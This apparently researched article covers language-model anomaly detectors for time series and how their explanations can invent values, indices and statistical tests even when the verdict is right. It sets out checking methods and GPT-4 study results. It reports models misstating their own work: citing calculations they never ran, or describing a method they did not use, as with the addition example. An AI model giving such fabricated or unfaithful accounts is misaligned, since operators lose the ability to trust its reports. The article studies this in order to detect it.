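# Correct anomaly labels with fabricated explanations from language models

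## Anomaly verdicts and the reasons given for them

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from the pattern of the rest. Most of the work concerns time series, which are values recorded in order of time, such as the load on a server, the temperature in a cold store or the electrical activity of a heart. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, that a departure may be the first sign of a failing machine, a fraud or an intrusion. Müller (2025), of Microsoft, discusses detection systems in a cloud environment in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, and finds it hard to name a practical application that doesn't need timely alerts.

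Conventional anomaly detectors output a score or a flag. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used large language models for this task, which answer in text and can therefore also give a reason. The verdict, or label, is the model's answer on whether and where the data is anomalous, and the explanation is the text it gives as the reason. An explanation is fabricated when it states something that the data or the model's actual working does not support. The term does not imply intent to deceive. A correct verdict can come with a fabricated explanation, such as one that cites neighbouring values that do not occur in the data, a wrong z-score (a value's distance from the mean, in standard deviations) or a statistical test the model never ran.

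### Kinds of anomaly

Anomaly detection compares a value with an expectation. In *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, Zhou and Yu (2024) define the value xₜ at time t as anomalous if |xₜ − x̂ₜ| > δ, where x̂ₜ is the value expected from the preceding points and δ is a threshold. For a random process, they define xₜ as anomalous if its probability, given the preceding points, is below some small number.

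- **A single extreme point** lies far outside the range of everything else. Zhou and Yu point out that one could shuffle the series and still find it.
- **A point odd only in its context** has a value that would be ordinary elsewhere in the series, such as midday traffic on a website at three in the morning. Shuffling hides it.
- **A level shift** moves the series to a new height and keeps it there. A spike, by contrast, falls back at once.
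- **A change in variability** leaves the average alone while the swings around it widen or shrink. Zhong and colleagues class it as contextual and measure it by comparing the variance in a short window with the variance one would expect there.

Other anomalies include a change in trend, a shift in the timing of a cycle, and unusual behaviour across several channels at once. Each kind requires different evidence. Explaining an extreme point requires its value and the usual range, explaining a contextual anomaly requires the neighbouring values, and explaining a level shift requires the averages before and after it. An explanation should include these numbers, but it can get them wrong.

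The data alone do not always show whether an anomaly matters. Müller shows the temperature record of an ultra-cold laboratory freezer with two alarms, one for a dip below the normal −81 °C and one for a pair of rises to between −72 and −74 °C. Both are large departures by any simple statistic. Müller traces the dip to a brief power cut and the rises to an open door, and judges that only the open door is likely to matter to the freezer's operators.

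### From a series to a verdict and a reason

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Deliver Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Anomaly Detection*, describe a complete method called LLMAD, which they ran mainly on a GPT-4 model from late 2023. LLMAD rescales the values to whole numbers to shorten the text, then lists them in a table with an index beside each. It retrieves similar stretches from the past, some normal and some anomalous, and puts them in the prompt as examples. The prompt also contains rules for what counts as an anomaly, definitions of spikes, dips and level shifts, and three steps to follow: look at the overall trend, look at local stretches, then recheck any suspected anomalies. It ends with the answer format, which has fields for the explanation, the verdict, the indices of the anomalous points, the type of anomaly and the level of alarm. The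 prompts require the explanation to use "precise data" and not merely repeat the rules.

One of the sample explanations lists five points. It describes point 63 as a spike of 706 between values of 462 and 329, and point 192 as a dip to 66 between 341 and 321. An answer like this contains many claims, meaning statements that a reader can check individually, and this detail gives the impression that the writer was looking at the data.

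The alternative is to draw the series as a line plot and give it to a model that accepts images. Zhou and Yu found that the models they tried detected anomalies better from plots than from text. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) gives a sample answer in which the verdict is an interval, from 01:45 to 02:15 on a July night, and the reason is a spike around 02:00. However, in *AnomSeer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) complain that models shown plots rely on coarse visual "eyeballing" when they should use finer numerical reasoning.

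A model can also review another detector's alarms. *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's Llama models to compare a suspicious stretch, drawn in blue, with a normal or predicted one in green. In one heart recording, the model correctly upheld the alarm, rejecting the match because the blue line stayed flat where the green line had peaks and a dip.

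### Why operators ask for the reason

According to Müller, people who receive an alert tend to ask why the system raised it and what caused the event. The first question is easy to answer for a simple detector. For example, a chart can show that the value lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. Many deep-learning detectors output only a score, so somebody has to go back to the history and the handbooks to work out what happened.

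A written reason could save operators work at several points. It helps with triage, since a minor spike can wait but a sustained rise in errors may not. It also narrows the search for a fault. Liu and colleagues note that an abrupt spike suggests a sudden incident, while a level shift points to deterioration. Finally, it helps operators decide whether to believe the alarm. They soon ignore a system that raises too many false alarms, and acting on a false alarm costs money, as when staff in Müller's hypothetical example rush to rescue food that is safe. In the interviews reported in *PIXAL* (2022), no analyst felt comfortable passing on a detector's findings without inspecting them first. An explanation full of specific values makes it look as if this inspection has already been done, so an operator may skip it even when the values are invented and no inspection took place.

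### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Suppose a server's response times over eight minutes are 20, 21, 19, 20, 85, 21, 20 and 19 milliseconds. Minute 5 is the anomaly. A model's label and its explanation can each be right or wrong, so four combinations are possible.

| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Minute 5 is anomalous: it is 85, between 20 and 21. | Minute 5 is anomalous: it is 85, between 48 and 52. |
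| **Wrong verdict** | Minute 3 is anomalous: at 19 it is the lowest value so far. | Minute 3 is anomalous: it is 91, between 21 and 20. |

A detector can reach a wrong verdict from true numbers when it lacks context. Müller gives the example of a shop with no sales on the Fourth of July. A detector with only the sales figures would flag the day and could correctly cite the zero sales, but anyone who knew the shop had closed for the holiday would see nothing unusual.

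The usual measure of detection is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found. With TP for correct alarms, FP for false alarms and FN for missed anomalies, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a basic detector raised 168 alarms, of which 39 were correct and 129 false. If those 39 were all the anomalies in the data, the detector's F1 is about 0.38. A Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters, given the plots and a short description of each dataset, then removed 48% of the false alarms and kept 85% of the correct ones. That leaves roughly 33 correct alarms and 67 false ones, with 6 correct ones lost, and raises F1 to about 0.47.

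The F1 calculation does not use the model's explanations. If the explanations were shuffled at random and each yes or no stayed in place, F1 would still be 0.47. The same is true of any score computed from labels alone, which is why the two answers in the top row of the table get the same score.

A verdict scored as right may be only partly right. Under a common scoring variant called point adjustment, a model that correctly flags one moment in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch. Zhong and colleagues advise against this practice because it can make random guesses look competitive. Liu and colleagues use it for their main scores, while Zhou and Yu use a different variant, affinity F1, so their figures are not directly comparable.

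### Accurate and faithful

An explanation is accurate if its checkable claims match the data, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict. It can have either property without the other.

In the example of the eight response times, the model might flag minute 5 because every worked example in the prompt had its anomaly in fifth place. It then writes that minute 5 is 85 and that its neighbours are 20 and 21. These values are correct, but they played no part in the verdict. In another case, the real value at minute 5 is 58, but the model misreads it as 85, flags it because 85 is so high, and writes that minute 5 is 85. The verdict is still right, since 58 is also far out of line. The explanation is inaccurate because it gives the wrong value, but it is faithful because that misread value led to the verdict.

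Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who already understood how the model works would not need the explanation, and that judges' ratings measure plausibility instead. Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), likewise warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the answer.

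Accuracy can be checked against the series, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model. For instance, one can erase the inputs that an explanation presents as decisive and see whether the decision changes, an approach Jacovi and Goldberg describe for explanations that highlight parts of a text. In the fifth-place example, altering the two neighbours would not change the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to pass such tests everywhere, and they prefer to grade faithfulness by degree.

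A fabricated explanation can fail on accuracy or on faithfulness. Inventing a neighbouring value is inaccurate, while claiming to have run a test that was never run is unfaithful, even if the reported result happens to be correct. The literature does not distinguish the two terms consistently. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use "faithful" for interpretations whose reasoning rests on detailed evidence in the series, which is closer to accuracy.

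### Explanations as evidence about the model

Explanation-based evaluation treats a model's written reason as evidence that the model understands the data or can be trusted. It is appealing because a verdict alone is weak evidence. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, including Claude and Grok, on recordings from a storage system in which engineers had deliberately caused disk, server and software failures. Most of the models reported an anomaly in every recording, so their verdicts were correct whenever something had failed but didn't show that they had recognised the failure. When the same models had to name the type of failure, their average F1 was only 0.21 with the best way of presenting the data, and their accuracy in locating the anomaly in time averaged 7% at best.

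Conventional detectors have a similar problem. The three that Stanzione and colleagues examined detected failures well but performed at about chance level when identifying which of the system's 171 measurements the failure had affected.

So evaluators judge the text of the explanations. Liu and colleagues asked five engineers to rate LLMAD's explanations for usefulness and readability; usefulness averaged 4.06 out of 5. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar survey of 247 members of the public. The task was to recognise household activities rather than anomalies, but it also involved producing a label and a reason from sensor data. The survey covered only cases in which the label was correct. Participants preferred GPT-4o's explanations to ones that fixed rules had assembled from the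 same sensor events.

Fiori and colleagues also found that some of GPT-4o's explanations went beyond what the sensors had recorded. In one case outside the survey, a conventional classifier had labelled a person who was watching television as taking medicines. GPT-4o, asked to put the classifier's reasons into words, wrote that the hand movements suggested "a medicine bottle or a pill". The sensors had registered moving hands and a presence in the dining room. Fiori and colleagues name over-reliance as the main risk. Five years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had used the example of a judge who consults a program's prediction of reoffending to argue that an explanation that convinces without being faithful may be the worst case.

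## Checking an explanation against the data

Suppose that a sensor produces ten readings and a model flags the seventh.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 35 | 21 | 19 | 20 |

The model's explanation is "35 is anomalous: it lies between 18 and 24 and has a z-score of 4.6." The label is right, since the other nine readings range from 19 to 22. However, the readings just before and after 35 are 20 and 21. Neither 18 nor 24 appears anywhere in the series, so an error of one or two positions cannot explain them. The z-score is harder to check because the term can refer to several calculations.

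### Variants of the z-score

The basic z-score formula is z = (x − m)/s, where x is the value, m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. To get s from n values, one adds up their squared distances from the mean, divides the total by n − 1 for the "sample" standard deviation or by n for the "population" one, and takes the square root.

The ten readings have a mean of 21.7, and their squared distances from it add up to 204.1. Dividing that sum by 9 and taking the square root gives s = 4.76 and a z-score of 13.3/4.76 = 2.79. Dividing by 10 instead gives s = 4.52 and a z-score of 2.94.

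Both calculations include 35, which raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Many detectors leave out the suspect point. The other nine readings have a mean of 20.22 and a sample standard deviation of 0.97, which gives 35 a z-score of 15.2. A detector that used only the six earlier readings would get 14.2.

In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a booklet for quality-control engineers, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) recommend a modified z-score that a few extreme values can barely affect. It uses the median instead of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the standard deviation. The MAD is the median of all the values' distances from their median. The modified z-score is 0.6745(x − median)/MAD, where the constant puts it on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score for normally distributed data. They suggest flagging any value that scores beyond 3.5. In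 the example, the median is 20 and the MAD is 1, so 35 scores 10.1.

| Calculation | Centre | Spread | Score of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten readings, sample standard deviation | 21.7 | 4.76 | 2.79 |
| All ten readings, population standard deviation | 21.7 | 4.52 | 2.94 |
| The other nine readings, sample standard deviation | 20.22 | 0.97 | 15.2 |
| Median and MAD | 20 | 1 | 10.1 |

None of these matches the model's 4.6, and no other choice of readings would produce it from a mean and standard deviation. If the calculation includes 35, the score cannot exceed 3, for reasons explained below. If it leaves 35 out, the remaining readings all lie between 19 and 22, so their mean is at most 22 and their standard deviation at most 2.12 (the value for the pair 19 and 22), which makes the score at least 13/2.12, or about 6.1.

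A checker who knew only the first formula would have correctly rejected 4.6, but would also have rejected 15.2, which is a legitimate figure. The same kind of mistake has occurred in checks of human-written papers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to recompute the p-values in published papers. Some of its disagreements with an earlier check by hand came from 11 p-values that the original researchers had corrected for multiple testing. The program didn't account for the corrections and counted the values as errors.

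So a checker needs to settle three things before calling a number invented. The first is how the number is defined. If the explanation or the prompt names a formula, the number has to match that formula. Otherwise, the checker should write down the acceptable formulas in advance. Accepting a number that matches any calculation is too generous. In the example, an invented z-score of 15 would pass because it is close to 15.2.

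A z-score also depends on the window, the stretch of data used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of a 75 °F temperature, which may have a modest z-score over a whole year but be a clear anomaly for January. If the ten readings came from a longer series and the model had seen all of it, 4.6 might be correct for the full series.

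A checker also needs a rule for handling rounded numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for verifying the figures in a model's answers, sets out rules for when two numbers match. A rule can require equality, allow rounding to a stated number of places, or allow a margin when the text contains a word such as "about". With a 10% margin, "about 3 standard deviations" would be acceptable for a value of 2.79, but "more than 3" would not. Loosening a rule can only increase how many numbers pass, so the error rate a checker reports depends on the rule chosen.

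Rounding can also make a correct explanation look wrong when a checker recomputes from the figures in it. If a model correctly wrote that the mean was 22, the standard deviation 5 and the z-score 2.8, recomputing from its rounded figures would give 13/5 = 2.6. Recomputing from the original readings removes the apparent error.

### How large a z-score can be

Some z-scores are impossible whatever the data. Let e be the distance of one value from the mean of n values. Distances from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 distances must add up to −e. Their squares have the smallest total when the distances are all equal, at −e/(n − 1) each, and that total is e²/(n − 1). Adding e² for the value itself, the sum of squares is at least

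e² + e²/(n − 1) = e²n/(n − 1).

Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root shows that the sample standard deviation s is at least |e|√n/(n − 1). Therefore

|z| = |e|/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

The same steps with the population standard deviation give a limit of √(n − 1).

For ten readings, the limits are 2.85 and exactly 3. No reading in a set of ten can therefore lie "more than 3 standard deviations from the mean" if the calculation includes that reading. Replacing the 35 in the example with 35,000 would raise its score only from 2.79 to 2.85.

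Iglewicz and Hoaglin, who credit the bound to Shiffler (1988), use it to criticize the popular rule of flagging z-scores above 3, which can never flag anything in a set of ten values. The largest possible z-score is 3.02 for 11 values and 4.25 for 20, and a score of 4.6, even allowing for rounding, needs at least 22 values. A checker can therefore reject some claims just by counting the readings. The bound does not apply when the mean and standard deviation are calculated without the point being scored, because such scores have no upper limit.

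A modest z-score is therefore weak evidence against an anomaly label. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199 and 203 and the eighth is 245.57, but its z-score is only 2.47, just under the highest possible for eight values. Two anomalies can lower each other's z-scores even further. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give ten values, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values have ordinary z-scores of 1.87 and 1.91, but their modified z-scores are about 26.

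### Working through the claims

With those points settled, the check itself is mostly bookkeeping.

1. Split the explanation into claims. The example has four: the flagged reading is 35, the one before it is 18, the one after it is 24, and its z-score is 4.6. The word "between" has to refer to neighbours in time here, since 35 is plainly not between 18 and 24 in size. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, had a model judge split every sentence that contained more than one checkable statement and merge repeats. It then labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or not verifiable. Had the explanation added that a power surge caused the jump, that claim would be not verifiable, because ten readings cannot confirm or refute it. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims against tables, similarly separates central claims from background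 ones about mechanisms or motives.

2. Check that each index exists. The positions run from 1 to 10, or from 0 to 9 in the convention of most programming languages. Index 12 exists in neither case, and index 10 exists only when counting from 1. If an explanation gives no index, the checker has to find the point by its value. That is easy for 35, which occurs once, but a remark about "the reading of 20" could refer to any of four points.

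3. Look up each quoted value and its neighbours. A checker can accept 35 at index 7 or index 6, but the same convention has to hold throughout. An explanation that puts 35 at index 6 and 19 at index 3 has counted from 0 in one case and from 1 in the other, so one of the two must be wrong. A real value can also turn up in the wrong place. In one case from Chen and colleagues, a model placed a series' maximum of 3.2724 at index 72. The value at index 72 was 0.2344, and the maximum was at index 100.

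4. Recompute each statistic from the data and write out the calculation, as *SciLens* requires for averages, ratios and differences. Percentages need the same care as z-scores. The reading of 35 is 75% above the one before it, 67% above the one after it and 61% above the mean.

5. Ask whether any named test could have been run. This means looking at whether the data contain what the test needs and whether the model had the means to do it. A comparison with the same hour last week is impossible if the model received only these ten readings. If the model had a tool for running code, its log should show the calculation. The absence of a log entry doesn't settle the matter, because a model can also do arithmetic in its written reasoning.

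6. Put the correct numbers into the explanation and see whether they still support the verdict. The corrected version of the example is that 35 lies between 20 and 21 and has a z-score of 2.79. It is a jump of 15, where no other step between neighbouring readings that leaves out the 35 is larger than 2. The verdict stands.

Grubbs' test, the subject of the NIST page, is useful for the last two steps. It looks for a single outlier in data that are otherwise roughly normal, and its statistic G is the largest z-score in the set, with the point included and the sample standard deviation. The two-sided test reports an outlier if

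G > ((N − 1)/√N) × √(t²/(N − 2 + t²)),

where N is the number of values and t comes from a standard table. The first factor is the maximum possible z-score, so the test makes allowance for the limit in short series. With ten readings and a 5% significance level, the threshold works out at about 2.29. The true score of 2.79 exceeds it comfortably, although it would fail the popular rule of 3. If the model had claimed that Grubbs' test gave G = 4.6, the checker could reject that figure at once, because G cannot exceed 2.85 here.

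A model can report correct numbers and still draw a conclusion that they don't support. Chen and colleagues describe a question about which of two series had the larger amplitude, meaning the difference between a series' maximum and minimum. The model correctly reported amplitudes of 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second series' amplitude was larger. Someone who checked only the values would have accepted this explanation.

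A program can do the lookups and recompute the statistics, but splitting free text into claims takes a person or another model. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract any stated minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. The extractor had to ignore figures about a longer history, such as an "all-time mean", which would otherwise look like errors. With GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku as extractors, the same five models were best at reporting the mean. This suggests that the choice of extractor did not affect which models ranked highest, but it doesn't show that each extraction was correct. A model can also judge the claims themselves. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) planted numerical errors to test how well models catch them. Even if the model that wrote the explanation saw a plot, the checker should use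 the underlying values where they are available.

Chen and colleagues checked the output of two specialised models, TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL, claim by claim. Each was built on a general model with about 7 billion parameters, and anomaly detection was one of six tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the claims using the series but not the correct answers, and its judgements matched a human annotator's on 95.8% of a sample of 240 claims. It judged that the data supported 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's.

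Whole explanations did much worse. Under a strict criterion for factual support, only 2.1% of TimeOmni-1's explanations and 11.2% of TimeOmni-VL's passed. A large drop is expected when one wrong claim is enough to fail an explanation. If each claim had an independent 50% chance of being right, an explanation with five claims would be entirely right about 3% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is for individual claims or whole explanations. These results are also weak evidence about much larger general-purpose models.

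An easier check compares the explanation's conclusion with the model's final answer. TimeOmni-VL passed this check in 92.2% of cases, but its reasoning was valid in only 34.3%, even when the judge accepted its stated premises. The example with the ten readings would also pass, since 35 is the anomaly in both its explanation and its verdict.

### Grading errors by consequence

Counting errors gives a misplaced decimal the same weight as an invented neighbour. Nuijten and colleagues used two grades for a similar problem. They called a p-value inconsistent if it did not match the figures reported with it, and grossly inconsistent if the mismatch also changed whether the result was statistically significant. About half of the psychology papers with significance tests had at least one inconsistency, but only one in eight had a gross one.

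The equivalent test for an anomaly explanation is whether its argument still supports the label after its factual errors are corrected. The following statements could all appear in explanations of the correct label for 35.

| Statement | Correct figures | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Its z-score is 2.8." | 2.79 | None. This is ordinary rounding. |
| "The spike is at index 6." | Position 7, or index 6 counting from 0 | None, if other indices follow the same convention. |
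| "It jumped from 22." | It jumped from 20; 22 came one reading earlier | The jump grows from 13 to 15, so the argument holds. |
| "It lies between 18 and 24." | 20 and 21 | The argument holds, but the quoted values are invented. |
| "Its z-score of 4.6 exceeds the limit of 3." | 2.79 or 2.94, with the point included | The argument fails under this definition. |
| "Readings stayed near 35 afterwards." | 21, 19 and 20 | The claim of a lasting shift fails. |

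In the last two rows the verdict is right, but the stated reason does not support it. The z-score argument could hold if the model had left the point out of its calculation, since 15.2 is well above 3. The claim about later readings is false either way. An operator who believed it would look for a lasting fault, although the sensor recorded only a single spike.

Grading errors by whether they change the verdict has a weakness when the anomaly is obvious. Almost any plausible neighbours would leave 35 looking high, so a model could invent them every time without changing the verdict. The invented 18 and 24 don't weaken the case that 35 is anomalous, but they are good evidence that the explanation didn't come from a careful reading of the series. Invented neighbours could mislead in a less obvious case. If the flagged reading were 23, it would stand out slightly between its true neighbours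 of 20 and 21 but look ordinary between 18 and 24.

It therefore makes sense to record, for each error, whether the number has any source in the data and whether the argument still holds once the number is corrected. An off-by-one index usually has a source, and correcting it usually leaves the argument intact. The argument also holds after the invented neighbours are corrected, though they have no source, while correcting a real value quoted from the wrong part of the series may break the argument.

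### Accuracy without faithfulness

Now suppose the model had written: "35 is anomalous: it lies between 20 and 21 and has a z-score of 2.79." Every claim passes the check, so the explanation is accurate. But it may still be unfaithful, since the model may have flagged 35 simply because it was the largest number in the list. Solatorio likewise notes that a figure can match its source even if the model's reasoning is unsound, and that users may read too much into a mark of verification.

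Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal computation of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation is correct arithmetic and would pass any check against the numbers, but it doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

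When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model also claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. This resembles an explanation that cites a statistical test nobody ran. It is somewhat weaker evidence than the addition case, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation and could have missed the calculation.

Another kind of experiment interferes with the model's written steps. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, adds numbers of up to six digits. Dalton let the model write out its working, then blocked its access to one part at a time and measured how much its predictions for later steps and the answer changed. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carried digits had more effect than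 blocking random parts of the text, which is evidence that the model was using those statements. However, a statement can have a large effect on these predictions without making the answer more accurate.

Dalton could read information about carried digits from the model's internal activity. But when Dalton replaced that activity with activity from a matching problem, the model never gave the answer that the changed carry should have produced in any of the 64 test pairs.

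Blocking parts of the text can test a stated reason only if the reason comes before the verdict. A language model writes its answer in order, so in "35 is anomalous: it lies between 20 and 21", the words after the colon cannot have influenced the verdict. They may still correctly describe what did influence it.

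## GPT-4 on four benchmarks: sensible reasons with wrong indices and values

*Can LLMs Serve As Time Series Anomaly Detectors?* (Dong, Huang and Cao, 2024) is an early study that put correct-sounding explanations with wrong numbers in their own category. It tested GPT-4-0125-preview, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3.

The first tests used short series of small whole numbers, where some mistakes were easy to see. LLaMA-3 flagged a value of 5, saying that its z-score of 1.29 was "greater than 2 standard deviations away from the mean". In another series it flagged the first value, a 1, as significantly lower than "the previous value (0)". But the first value has no previous value, and 1 is not lower than 0. Both verdicts were also wrong, so anyone who checked them would have distrusted the reasons. GPT-4's mistakes in the main experiment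 were harder to notice because the reasoning around them often made sense.

### The experiment and the counts

The main experiment used four public datasets. YAHOO and IOPS come from monitoring online services, while ECG and SVDB contain heart recordings. Dong and colleagues hand-picked 100 segments of 1,080 values from each dataset for variety. Anomalous points made up 1.4% of the YAHOO segments and 3.8% of the IOPS segments, but 20% of ECG and 28% of SVDB.

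GPT-4 received each segment as a list of numbers, with an instruction to think about how the series would look as a picture. The prompt limited GPT-4's output to the indices of the anomalies and a short explanation, so it could not write out intermediate steps.

Dong and colleagues then sorted the explanations by hand into three categories. Good explanations gave a reasonable reason and the correct index. Bad ones did not explain the flagged points well or accompanied a failure to detect the anomalies. Reasonable explanations that got an index or a value wrong were labeled "good explanation with hallucination in values".

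| Dataset | Good | Good, but with a wrong index or value | Share with a wrong index or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAHOO | 25 | 24 | 49% |
| ECG | 26 | 5 | 16% |
| SVDB | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| IOPS | 25 | 35 | 58% |
| All four | 85 | 67 | 44% |

The shares in the last column exclude the bad explanations. If Dong and colleagues sorted all 400, then 248 were bad, and the 67 with wrong numbers were 17% of the total. The 44% figure is more useful for judging whether to trust the numbers in a convincing explanation, while the 17% is better for estimating how often the problem would come up in a stream of alerts. Either way, it is hard to agree with the paper's summary that GPT-4 "often presents as a great explainable time series anomaly detector", because only 85 of the 400 explanations, or 21%, were good and free of wrong numbers.

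The count also misses some invented numbers, because explanations with both poor reasoning and a wrong value went into the bad category, where wrong values were not counted. The boundary between bad explanations and hallucinations is not entirely clear either. In one case, GPT-4 mistook a dip for a spike. Dong and colleagues describe this as a poor explanation, but their appendix lists errors of direction among the hallucinations.

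### Why single points produced more errors

GPT-4's acceptable explanations contained wrong numbers in 59 of 109 cases (54%) on the two service-monitoring datasets, YAHOO and IOPS, and in 8 of 43 cases (19%) on the two heart datasets, ECG and SVDB. Dong and colleagues connect the difference to the kind of anomaly. YAHOO and IOPS contain many spikes and dips, and the natural way to explain a spike is to state where it is and how high it goes. ECG and SVDB contain more changes of pattern, which a model can describe in words, such as by saying that the rhythm becomes irregular halfway through.

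The whole difference could come from how many numbers the explanations quoted. If GPT-4 had an independent 19% chance of getting each number wrong on all four datasets, explanations with one number would match the 19% for the heart datasets. Explanations of spikes in the service data that quoted four numbers would contain an error 1 − 0.81⁴ = 57% of the time, close to the 54% for that data. This is a guess, because Dong and colleagues did not count the numbers in each explanation.

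The lists of indices partly support this. An explanation can leave out positions, but the prompt required GPT-4 to list indices for every anomaly it reported. Some lists contained impossible entries, such as index 1,200 in a series of 1,000 values.

| Dataset | Segments with impossible indices, out of 100 | Median number of impossible indices in those segments |
|---|---|---|
| YAHOO | 24 | 2 |
| ECG | 29 | 460 |
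| SVDB | 21 | 260 |
| IOPS | 28 | 3 |

Impossible indices were about as common in the heart recordings as in the service data, but each affected answer contained far more of them. GPT-4 showed the same tendency on 300 artificial series, 60 for each of five kinds of anomaly. For each of the two kinds of single-point anomaly, 10 of the 60 series had impossible indices, usually about one. For changes in cycle, trend or shape, 12 to 17 of the 60 did, and the average number of impossible indices ranged from 83 to 143. Better tracking of positions therefore doesn't explain why the heart explanations contained fewer errors. It is more likely that they mentioned fewer positions.

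GPT-4's answers could be useful even when they included impossible indices. When Dong and colleagues excluded the segments with such answers, the F1 score rose slightly on YAHOO but fell from 0.29 to 0.15 on ECG and from 0.10 to 0.02 on IOPS. They infer that GPT-4 invented indices more often in segments with many anomalous points, where it also found some real ones. A monitoring system that threw out every answer with an impossible index would lose those detections.

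### Vague explanations look cleaner

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3, training it further on 1,000 examples. They wrote a program that generated artificial series, inserted anomalies and described them using templates, and GPT-4 reworded the descriptions. The fine-tuned model then explained anomalies in the 300 artificial series. Of its explanations, 78 were good and another 15 were good except for a wrong index or value. Those 15 are 16% of the 93, compared with 44% for GPT-4 on the benchmarks.

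The small model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3, did worse than GPT-4 on artificial series of 100 values, although this comparison makes it look more reliable. LLaMA-3 gave impossible indices for 63 of 100 series, and GPT-4 for 11. In the affected series, LLaMA-3 gave 198 impossible indices on average, almost twice the number of values in each series. Its F1 score for extreme single points in the artificial series was 0.05, against 0.46 for GPT-4.

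The low error share is more likely due to vague wording. Dong and colleagues found LLaMA-3's explanations more general, and quote one that attributed the anomalies to "sudden changes in the value of the time series". That description fits nearly any series with a spike, so a checker can find almost nothing wrong with it. In their manual review, they rated GPT-4's descriptions as more specific and more accurate. The two error shares come from different data, and Dong and colleagues give no count of GPT-4's explanations for the artificial series, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the shares is due to vagueness.

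LLaMA-3's error rate was also no higher for single points than for patterns. Among its acceptable explanations, 8 of 58 for points and 7 of 35 for patterns had a wrong number. This could be because the model left out numbers even when describing spikes, but 15 errors are too few to show that.

The ten sensor readings used earlier (20, 21, 19, 20, 22, 20, 35, 21, 19, 20) show how counting faulty explanations rewards vagueness.

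| Explanation | Numbers to check | Wrong | Counted as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The values change suddenly." | 0 | 0 | No |
| "Reading 7 is 35, up from 20." | 3 | 0 | No |
| "Reading 7 is 35, up from 20 and followed by 21, while the others range from 18 to 22." | 6 | 1 (the lowest is 19) | Yes |

The last explanation gives an operator the most information and has five of its six numbers right, but it is the only one that counts as faulty. The first counts as error-free, even though it would not help an operator decide what to do.

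The same problem arises outside anomaly detection. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers that small language models gave to general-knowledge questions. Under their rule, a vague or incomplete answer counts as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer or contains a specific false detail. If the question is the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as a hallucination because the date is false, but "I am not sure" does not. The rule makes sense for counting false statements, and Valjakka and colleagues explicitly separate it from the general quality of an answer. However, anyone who reads the resulting rate as a measure of quality will prefer a model that makes fewer specific claims.

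Developers may also have good reasons to want fewer numbers in explanations. In *AXIS*, Lan, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a system to explain anomalies in terms of shapes, such as a sudden spike or a break in a cycle. Their prompts for generating the training explanations discouraged "quoting raw values", which they considered a superficial strategy. This is reasonable, since a list of values does not by itself explain why a pattern is abnormal. But a system trained this way could give fewer wrong numbers than GPT-4 without reading the data any better. AXIS also receives the interval to be explained as input, so it has less opportunity to get the location wrong.

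A fairer comparison would report how many checkable claims each explanation makes and what share of them are wrong. It would list explanations with no checkable claims separately. The checking procedure described earlier already gives the first two figures.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Dong and colleagues do not report how often two people sorting the same explanations would agree. Valjakka and colleagues did measure this, by having a second person label 300 of their answers. The two annotators agreed on 90.3% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

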